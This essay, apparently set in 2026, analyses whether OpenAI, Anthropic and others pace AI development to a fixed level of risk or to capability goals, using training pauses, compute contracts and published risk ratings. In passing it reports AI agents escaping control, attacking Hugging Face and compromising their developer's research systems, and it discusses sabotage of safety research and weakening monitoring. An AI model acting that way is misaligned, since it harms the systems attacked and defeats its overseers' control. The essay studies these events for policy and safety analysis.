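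Staff departures are a more convincing part of the explanation for OpenAI's pause. By mid-August the company had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Slowing down to keep staff is the kind of concession that Redwood Research predicts from developers with limited political will. Such a pause may reduce the danger considerably, but its length would depend on what satisfies the staff.

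A shortage of computing power could also have made a pause cheaper, since chips that aren't training a model can serve customers. OpenAI was short of capacity in September, when it turned away new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. But if it had wanted to save chips, it would have been odd to add monitoring that uses 20% more computing, or to spend heavily on agents that attack its own systems. A shortage might help explain why the largest run stayed on hold, but not why OpenAI stopped all tool use by its latest models for a week in September.

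### Testing the three readings

The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of a capability target, in which a developer keeps to its schedule whatever happens. OpenAI and Anthropic both let concerns about risk override their schedules for weeks, and OpenAI abandoned a training run. However, a developer that cared mainly about capability could easily accept delays this short. OpenAI's two halts in training its latest models lasted about 20 days in total, a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Neither company announced that it would build less capable models as a result.

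The companies stopped only after accidents, but they may still have had a risk target, because an accident is evidence about the level of risk. Suppose a company will accept a 0.5% chance per month that a model in training does serious damage outside the company, and believes the real chance is 0.1%. After an escape, it raises its estimate to 2%. It should then stop until new safeguards have cut the risk by at least three quarters, which from outside would look the same as stopping out of embarrassment.

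OpenAI's two pauses offer a way to separate these possibilities. By OpenAI's own account, the September escape was less serious than the July one, but its response in September was broader in one respect, because it stopped all training of its latest models and not only reinforcement learning on those meant for release. A developer with a risk target might do this if the newer models were more dangerous, or if a second escape showed that the summer's repairs had worked less well than it believed. A developer without one might do it because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had made the public much less forgiving in the meantime. OpenAI's estimates of the risk before and after each event would settle the question, but it published none, and it gave no numerical condition for resuming either time.

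The pauses also can't show how a company behaves when its main rival stops. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses probably overlapped, and neither company announced its pause when it began. OpenAI's September halt was public, but it ended within a week, too soon for a competitor to visibly change its plans.

Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is the most promising evidence that a company acts on a risk target. It was longer than either of OpenAI's halts, it delayed an entire new model rather than only the riskiest parts of later training, and Amodei did not cite a new accident. But Anthropic lost little of its lead, and it has not published the level of risk at which it would have waited longer.

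## Target dates for advanced AI and spending on computing power

A pause of a few weeks makes little difference to a developer if it still finishes on the day it had planned. Announced dates and computing capacity bought years in advance may therefore be a better test of whether a developer has a capability target than the pauses of 2026. A developer with such a target would keep to its dates and purchases whatever it learned about the risk.

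### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI has set the clearest dates. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman described plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, 2025).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once. The definition allows for human help, so OpenAI may well be right, but outsiders can't check a claim that depends so much on what counts as an intern.

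OpenAI met this goal on time, although it had paused some training that summer. In the same post, it repeated the date for the second goal, March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

OpenAI promised to slow or stop this work if going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and it admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A developer with a pure capability target would not attach this condition. But the condition is harder for outsiders to check than the March 2028 target date, because only OpenAI can decide what is unacceptable.

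The goal may also conflict with OpenAI's safety framework, because an automated researcher could plausibly reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement, at which the framework requires a halt. OpenAI has published a target date for the researcher but not for the safeguards that would end a halt. If the researcher is ready before the safeguards, OpenAI will have to choose between the goal and the framework. That choice would be much better evidence of whether it acts on a stable level of acceptable risk than anything it has written so far.

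### Goals and forecasts

A company works to meet a goal, but someone who makes a forecast may not want it to come true. When progress is slower than expected, a forecaster changes the date, while a company with a goal may buy more chips. Goals and forecasts are easy to confuse when the forecaster runs an AI company. In 2025, The Information described OpenAI's two dates as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI now calls the first date a goal.

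By October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). At Davos in January, he had expected it in five to ten years and had been open to a slower pace, so he was evidently making forecasts rather than announcing a schedule. Digg reported in November that his colleague Shane Legg saw a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning roughly AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can. Neither man's forecasts show what Google DeepMind would do if the technology looked too dangerous when it arrived.

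Anthropic has a goal but no target date for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's advice in September that companies should pursue self-improving AI very carefully, if at all.

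| Who | Aim or expectation | Kind | Date | What has become of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | Goal | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Goal | March 2028 | Date repeated in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI that builds better AI | Goal, on Mowshowitz's reading | None | Under way |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Forecast | Two to three years from October 2026 | Much earlier than his January forecast |
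| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Forecast, 65% likely | Before 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic | A policy on the pace of AI development | Safety goal | 15 January 2027 | Open |

The last row is a date for finishing a piece of safety work, and Anthropic's safety roadmap contains others. No leading company appears to have published a dated goal for the level of catastrophic risk itself, such as getting the yearly chance of a model escaping its developer's control below one in 10,000 by March 2028. Progress towards such a goal would be far harder to measure than progress towards an automated researcher, which partly explains why companies set dates for capabilities and not for risk. Without a dated goal for risk, managers cannot fall behind schedule on it as they can on capabilities.

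### Pachocki's call for a slowdown

OpenAI published Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) on the same day as its report on automated research. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and argued that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so quickly. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, because he thought no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, took the essay as a sign that even people at the top of the industry were coming to agree on a slowdown.

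The other post suggested that OpenAI was doing the opposite. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, whereas before June they had done less than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that the two posts came three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

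The contrast is less damning than it looks. Days of agent work measure effort, and OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much. OpenAI also said that companies should have to publish such figures, and it would not have released its own if it had wanted to hide its acceleration. Pachocki did not call for an immediate stop, since "for much longer" allows a lab to continue for a while.

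The strongest argument Pachocki saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other people's AI. Kahn calls this circular because it makes more powerful AI the remedy for powerful AI. The argument could still be right if the defensive systems are trustworthy and are ready before the attackers' systems, but Pachocki himself thought that alignment was unsolved and that developers were losing their ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

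Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He did not think that greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for researchers collectively. His reasoning suggests that OpenAI wants an automated researcher more to keep up with rivals than for its own sake, so it might drop the 2028 date if everyone else slowed down. However, he also lists the automated researcher first among OpenAI's priorities.

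He also wrote that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling, which is close to the principle behind a risk target. But he did not say how much confidence is enough, and neither did Altman when he explained the summer pause.

### Capacity ordered years in advance

Companies have to order computing power long before they use it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data end in mid-2026, which is too early to tell whether the summer's incidents affected this growth, and they cover the whole market rather than any one company's intentions.

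EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in a 10 November amendment to its prospectus. The total had been $895.4 billion in an amendment about a week earlier. That earlier total excluded a further $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

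Some of this capacity is for models that nobody has designed yet. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that $125–150 billion of the commitments in the October version of the prospectus were for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic knows that it will have the chips and roughly what they will cost, but it can't know how dangerous the models of 2030 will be or whether its safety methods will work on them.

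Most of the contracts are hard to cancel. A confidential version of the prospectus described commitments of at least $518 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that about 80% of that sum either cannot be canceled or must be paid whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. That share matches what Anthropic owed Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. The main exception was a deal with Elon Musk's xAI for up to $84.5 billion of computing, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the later total has conditions or termination rights attached, which leaves about three quarters firm.

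A developer that expected to stop at some level of risk would pay extra for the right to cancel its computing contracts. The exit terms reported so far mostly concern notice periods, defaults and breaches of contract, and none of them depends on how dangerous the models turn out to be.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to add up. Its Stargate project is a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, but OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. By August 2026 the company was shifting from Stargate towards leasing capacity from cloud providers, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. Leasing can be more flexible than building, though Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon show that it isn't always.

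Anthropic plans its spending on computing power around a specific level of financial risk. Amodei explained in December 2025 that if the company bought too little capacity, it could lose customers to competitors, and if it bought too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it. EconoTimes reports that he plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what he expects, so that Anthropic could still pay its bills if demand were weak. Demand is much easier to forecast than a catastrophe, but Amodei was uncertain about demand too, and he still chose a cautious percentile to plan around. Anthropic has published no equivalent for catastrophic risk, although it warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

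### The cost of idle capacity

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, or about $194 million a day. If it used nothing it was paying for during a six-week period, the minimum length of the pretraining delay it announced in November, it would waste about $8 billion. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of around $117 billion a year after the first 12 months.

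Money that Anthropic owes whether or not it trains a dangerous model should not itself affect that decision, but the model may bring in the revenue to pay it. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate it would earn about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the year's obligations, so it has to keep growing or use its savings. A board in that position has a strong financial incentive to believe that the next model is safe enough to sell.

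However, Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before it sold shares to the public, nearly twice the first year's obligations. It could afford to stop training new models for a year if it kept selling the old ones. A halt of several years would be much harder to survive, as customers left for better models.

However, a company needs computing power whether or not it is pursuing a particular level of capability. Every answer Claude gives a customer uses some. In the second quarter Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion. Safety work needs computing power too. OpenAI reports that between 20 July and 6 August most of the computing power in its reinforcement-learning experiments with Astra-class models went on testing safety and security improvements. So a company with a strict risk target could also sign large contracts if it expected many customers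 for models it considered safe. The totals don't separate out the capacity meant for training more powerful models.

OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that restricting one model leaves very little computing power idle. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

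This makes a pause cheaper, so existing contracts are a weaker excuse for not pausing. It also makes a pause less effective, because researchers keep working on other models that may become the next frontier. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and proposed that discussions about the pace of AI cover what companies do with computing power they can no longer use as planned.

### Plans after the summer incidents and the fall in AI shares

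If leaders adjust capability to risk, the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of the summer should have changed their plans. Shares in AI-related companies then fell sharply in October and November as investors doubted that the spending would pay off soon enough, and this fall should have had the larger effect if money matters more to leaders than risk.

The incidents moved release dates by weeks but did not change the March 2028 goal, which OpenAI repeated seven weeks after it discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems.

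They did not reduce Anthropic's spending plans either. Its deals with Musk's companies for computing through 2029 were worth up to $84.5 billion in the confidential prospectus and up to $120.5 billion in the public one. Around 30 September it also began signing purchase agreements and leases for data centres dedicated to its own use, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Its total commitments were listed as $518 billion in the confidential version and $900.9 billion in November. The two totals may not cover the same things, so they do not show that commitments nearly doubled in six weeks.

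The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report on 21 August that OpenAI was already considering 2027 for its share listing. Altman's announcement in September that the company would not list in 2026 may therefore not have been the costly response to risk that it appeared to be. Safety may still have been one reason from the beginning, because the report came after the Hugging Face attack. The market slump was not the original cause, because the report came before the shares fell.

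The slump mainly affected how much money OpenAI could raise. The company lowered its funding target by $10 billion after some investors cut their commitments (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). A week later, it was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expected in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), but this was because candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres had just won seats in the US midterm elections. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, soon said that the expansion would go ahead (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026).

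Anthropic went ahead with its share sale at a time that Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026) called just about the worst for the industry in recent memory. It priced the shares at $83, above the range it had expected (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $93.5 billion (Reuters, *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026), although the shares lost about a tenth of their value on their second day. The company's commitments rose by $5.5 billion during the slump.

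Neither the incidents nor the slump visibly changed the companies' long-term plans. The incidents had more effect on when they released models, and the slump had more effect on OpenAI's fundraising, which partly depended on investors' decisions. The weak response to evidence of danger favours the view that leaders aim for a level of capability over the view that they aim for a level of risk. The weak response to the slump counts somewhat against the idea that leaders simply respond to financial incentives, but it is limited evidence because shares fell for two months and the companies could still raise tens of billions of dollars.

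### Model releases before and after July

The list gives the dates of the main releases over the same period from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that announced training pauses. It leaves out some intermediate models.

- **February 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex.
- **April:** Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only.
- **June:** Anthropic puts a safer version of Mythos on general release.
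- **Summer:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after a delay by the US government.
- **July:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- **1 September:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 to approved partners.
- **3 September:** OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra.
- **Late September:** OpenAI cancels the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **November:** OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is also available by this month.
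- **30 November:** Anthropic announces its pretraining delay and pauses the general release of new advanced models.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) offered several explanations for a noticeable lull at the AI frontier in August. The labs might be frightened by what they were seeing, trying to shut out competitors, cutting costs before selling shares, or short of computing power. He also noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so this was easier for them than it would be for a lab whose only product is AI.

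The lull ended in the first three days of September. OpenAI may have released models slightly less often afterwards. It had moved from version 5.3 in February to 5.6 by July, an average of eight weeks or less per step. Customers then waited at least eight weeks after Astra for GPT-6.2 because OpenAI had cancelled the model in between. Anthropic continued to release a new version every two or three months. Version numbers are a poor measure of capability, and the autumn's models partly reflected decisions made before July, so a real change of pace might not show until 2027.

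Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the best candidate for such a change. Anthropic delayed a new model by itself, although Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus a month earlier that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A cynic might still say that Anthropic waited until it had investors' money, because the announcement came 11 days after its shares began trading. The delay has no published end date, and Anthropic is still paying for the chips.

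## Whether safety improvements have been followed by faster development

The leading companies kept most of their long-term plans after the bad news of summer 2026. Their response to safety improvements is a more direct test of whether they have a target level of risk, because a developer with such a target should respond to better safety by building or releasing something more capable.

Outsiders need to know the residual risk of successive models to run this test. Anthropic has published the fullest record. Its Risk Reports cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and explain why it chose to continue. In early 2026, Williams and Freund found that no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way.

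### Anthropic's ratings since 2025

Anthropic rates overall risk in words such as "low". Its longest series of ratings covers misalignment risk, which it first called sabotage risk. This is the risk that a model will misuse its access to an organisation's systems and so make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. Anthropic repeated it almost word for word in February 2026, in a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and in its first full *Risk Report* (2026). Later ratings appeared in an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, in Anthropic's system card (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in a second Risk Report, described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

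| Published | Most capable models covered | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

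Anthropic built more capable models throughout this period. By its own account, the risk it accepted rose in April and may have risen again by August.

In February, Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "very low", from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and from novel weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty. By August all three ratings were "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. The blogger calls the automated research rating unchanged, which doesn't match the February document.

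These ratings are very coarse. A risk can grow several times over and still be "very low", and the April rating shows that the risk did grow while staying in that category. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and would lean towards "medium" for misalignment in August. Anthropic had trouble with the distinction too. The summary of its June system card gave the alignment risk as "low" until 25 June, when the company corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, it rated the risk "low".

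Outside reviewers have supported some of Anthropic's ratings. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several parts of the argument weak. Its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, which Anthropic could not have known when it decided to release the model. A separate METR review (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research, although later evidence showed that the model could not do such research by itself.

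### Better safeguards and a higher risk

The April assessment comes closest to the test described above, because safety and capability both improved. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released and said its monitoring had improved. But the model was also much more capable, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk had risen.

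Total risk can rise even when safety improvements help a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the improvements halved the risk from a model of any given ability, while the new model's extra ability and independence tripled it. The risk would end up 50% higher than before, but without the improvements it would have been 200% higher.

A developer aiming to keep risk at its February level would have held Mythos Preview back further or used it less. One with a capability target would have gone ahead, as Anthropic did internally. But going ahead would also fit a fixed limit on risk, if that limit was higher than the risk in either month. The episode also counts as risk compensation only if the safety improvements led Anthropic to build or use a more capable model than it otherwise would have, and it may have planned to train Mythos Preview anyway.

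Anthropic concluded that it would have to "accelerate our progress on risk mitigations" to keep risks low. A developer with a risk target could reason this way, since it can hold risk down with either more safety work or less capability. Such a developer would also have to slow down if its safety work fell behind.

Anthropic also changed what it was rating. In February the category included innocent mistakes a model might make in a high-stakes situation. In April Anthropic excluded such mistakes but broadened the outcomes from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful". The first change should lower the rated risk and the second should raise it, so even precise numbers would have been hard to compare across the two months.

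### Why the August rating rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of the summer's incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it chose the higher rating to allow for uncertainty. The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review that Anthropic had an instance of Claude write with access to internal messages and documents.

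Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering rating than it thought its arguments required. However, Axios reports that the company was not slowing development broadly and was using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so this was not necessarily a sacrifice for safety. The Next Web reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, and that the company thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

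Anthropic did take precautions with Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, the company added a review that it carries out before staff can use a model widely, and at first staff used Model 2 only where controls were better. The company also paused its riskier training for several weeks that summer. But if "very low" had been a firm limit, a rating of "low" should have led to a broader slowdown until the risk came back down.

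Anthropic never promised to keep risk "very low". In the February report it argued that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and a leading AI company could do a lot of good. It added that the benefits might become "more load-bearing" in its argument if the risks increased. On this reasoning, the acceptable level of risk rises with the expected benefits, so a company could accept more risk from each new generation of models and still be following its principles.

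### A rating that Anthropic had to correct

Anthropic also found that its February rating for known weapons had been too low. Since May 2025, when it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, its filters for biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors assess its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging, so nobody could see what the filters would have caught.

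Anthropic used another model to search the old transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that came from contractors and were not part of deliberate safety testing, and found no clear misuse. The company then raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

The February estimate had therefore left out one way for people to misuse Anthropic's models. A company that sincerely held a risk target could exceed it because of a similar omission. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. A developer with a risk target should respond by leaving a wider safety margin as well as fixing the fault.

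### A threshold that moved

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May, which makes its ratings from before and after harder to compare. In February, the threshold was whether its models could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make such weapons, and the company judged that they could not. The Next Web reports that by August, Anthropic thought its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold of replacing scarce experts.

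This looks as though Anthropic moved the threshold just before a model crossed it. The old and new thresholds aren't exactly comparable, because the new one also covers a wider range of weapons. The practical difference was probably small because, as Williams and Freund explain, the company's own commitment at its weapons thresholds was to maintain at least its ASL-3 safeguards, which it already had.

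Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a lab to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when the danger is obvious. A company that did both might keep its risk fairly steady, but it would be relying on its leaders' judgement when they most wanted to release a model. Thresholds are supposed to prevent that reliance.

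### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

OpenAI's highest rating for cyberattacks rose from High in February 2026 to Critical in September, and it released the models that received those ratings. It published no estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards kept that risk steady.

Approval by Google DeepMind's governance body likewise shows only that the body considered the risk acceptable, not whether the risk was just below some limit or a hundred times lower. If the companies published even a rough probability of catastrophe with each decision, outsiders could see whether it returned to the same level after each safety improvement.

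In August, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. He did not say how much misalignment would be unacceptable.

### Filters that made a release possible

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case of better safeguards letting a company offer the public more capability. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a single newer model. According to the security blogger's summary, Fable 5 has broader filters, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Once Fable 5's filters were ready, Anthropic could sell everyone a model at least comparable to the one it had withheld.

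Anthropic therefore used some of the safety gain to give more people access. This is consistent with a risk target, since the company relaxed its restriction when its protection improved. It is also consistent with a company that simply wanted to sell its best model and in effect could not do so without filters. If the filters had turned out to be weak, a company with a risk target would have held the model back for longer, whereas one interested mainly in revenue would have looked for a reason to release it anyway.

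Estimates of the risk from hacking before and after the release would help settle the question. But hacking is not one of the main categories in Anthropic's Risk Reports, so there are no ratings to compare.

### Less time for safety tests

A company can also use a safety gain to save time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models for dangerous capabilities, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one recalled that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

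If the automated tests could find in a week what people had once taken months to find, OpenAI used an improvement in safety work to release models sooner, while knowing about as much as before about each model's dangers. If the new tests found less, OpenAI was releasing models it understood less well. The tester's recollection that some problems had taken weeks of persistent effort to uncover favours the second explanation. But better tools might have found the same problems much faster, and the newspaper's report could not show how many the shorter tests missed.

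Competition was an obvious reason to hurry in either case. An executive with no fixed view of acceptable risk could cut testing from months to days because a rival was about to release a model.

Since then, OpenAI has been more willing to let test results change its plans, as it did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. But time for testing and review is still short. The UK's AI Security Institute could not finish some of its work on GPT-6 Astra before the release, and the new review Anthropic does before using a model internally is much shorter than its main review.

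These cases don't show whether testing has become longer or shorter overall. Models now work by themselves for hours or days, so a thorough test may take longer than it did in 2023, even with better tools. A useful record would show how many days each tester had, how much of the work was automated, and how many serious problems people found only after release.

### Product engineers moved to security

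Anthropic's temporary transfer of about 150 product engineers in the spring of 2026 was a more visible sacrifice. If they were away for two or three months, Anthropic gave up 25 to 40 years of one engineer's time. Nolan reports that the company also tightened access to its systems and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

This probably reduced the risk, because a model is harder to steal or release by accident if it runs on computers that can send very little to the outside world. The criteria that teams had to meet before returning to product work also resemble a risk target, because they delayed new features until protection improved.

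But product engineers mainly build features around the models, so moving them may not have slowed the training of more capable models. Anthropic had trained Model 2 and was using it heavily by mid-July. A developer with a capability target could therefore accept this transfer more easily than a pause in training. Security also mattered to Anthropic's customers and prospective investors, who would not want a thief or a rival to obtain its models.

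Anthropic didn't obviously release models faster after the engineers returned to product work, which is slight evidence against the idea that it immediately used its safety gain to develop faster. However, the release schedule depends on more than product staff, and Claude was also helping Anthropic's researchers work faster.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above the previous model's 33%.

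Without this step, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points between the two models. It rose by 48, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase. If 33% had been the most hacking ability Moonshot would accept, it would have had to give up the whole increase. A developer with a capability target and a limited safety budget might well choose the smaller reduction, because it would still get nearly all of the planned improvement, with a modest loss in one area.

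The scores measure the model's ability, not the risk it poses. A loss of 9.5 points could prevent a lot of harm if the tasks the model could no longer do were the most dangerous ones. But they might equally have been tasks that an attacker could easily do with other tools.

Removing dangerous knowledge makes particular sense for Moonshot because it publishes its models' weights. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can switch off a filter, but they would have to train the model further to add the missing knowledge. Moonshot may also have hoped to reassure customers or officials who were worried about hacking. The model was less useful to attackers than it would have been with that knowledge, but much more useful to them than its predecessor.

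Despite the measure, Moonshot's model led all open-weight models on an independent index of general ability by early December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The case would be better evidence of a risk target if the company had accepted a lower rank to remove more.

### Whether offsetting has only just begun

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of whether AI companies release models faster, or build more capable ones, after safety improves. Gan's estimate that developers offset about a quarter of a safety gain comes from a simulation. The cases above are too few and too different from one another to estimate the real figure, and in most of them safety and capability improved together for reasons that outsiders cannot separate.

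A proper study would need a dated list of safety improvements and an estimate of how much each reduced risk. The researcher would then compare companies' plans, rather than release dates, before and after each improvement, since a model released a month later was probably already in training. The researcher would also need to account for rivals' releases and new supplies of chips. Companies have most of this information but publish little of it. A safety technique shared between companies might allow a useful comparison if some could adopt it months before others for reasons unrelated to their own plans.

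Even a careful study of the years before 2026 might find that faster development offset very little of the gain from safety improvements. If Trammell was right in 2024 that safety concerns were not yet restraining developers much, a safety breakthrough in those years could not have led to much more capability, because companies were already building nearly everything they could. He thought this offsetting had a good chance of becoming stronger later.

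Anthropic and OpenAI were showing more restraint by late 2026. Both had held back models over safety concerns, and better safety methods could have shortened those delays.

The frontier model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed may provide the next test. Amodei attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment, so a breakthrough in either should allow training to begin sooner. If Anthropic then trains the model it had planned, it will have used the breakthrough to save time, and the model may still be safer than it would have been without the breakthrough. If Anthropic instead trains a much more capable model because it now feels able to control one, that will be better evidence of a risk target than anything the companies have done so far.
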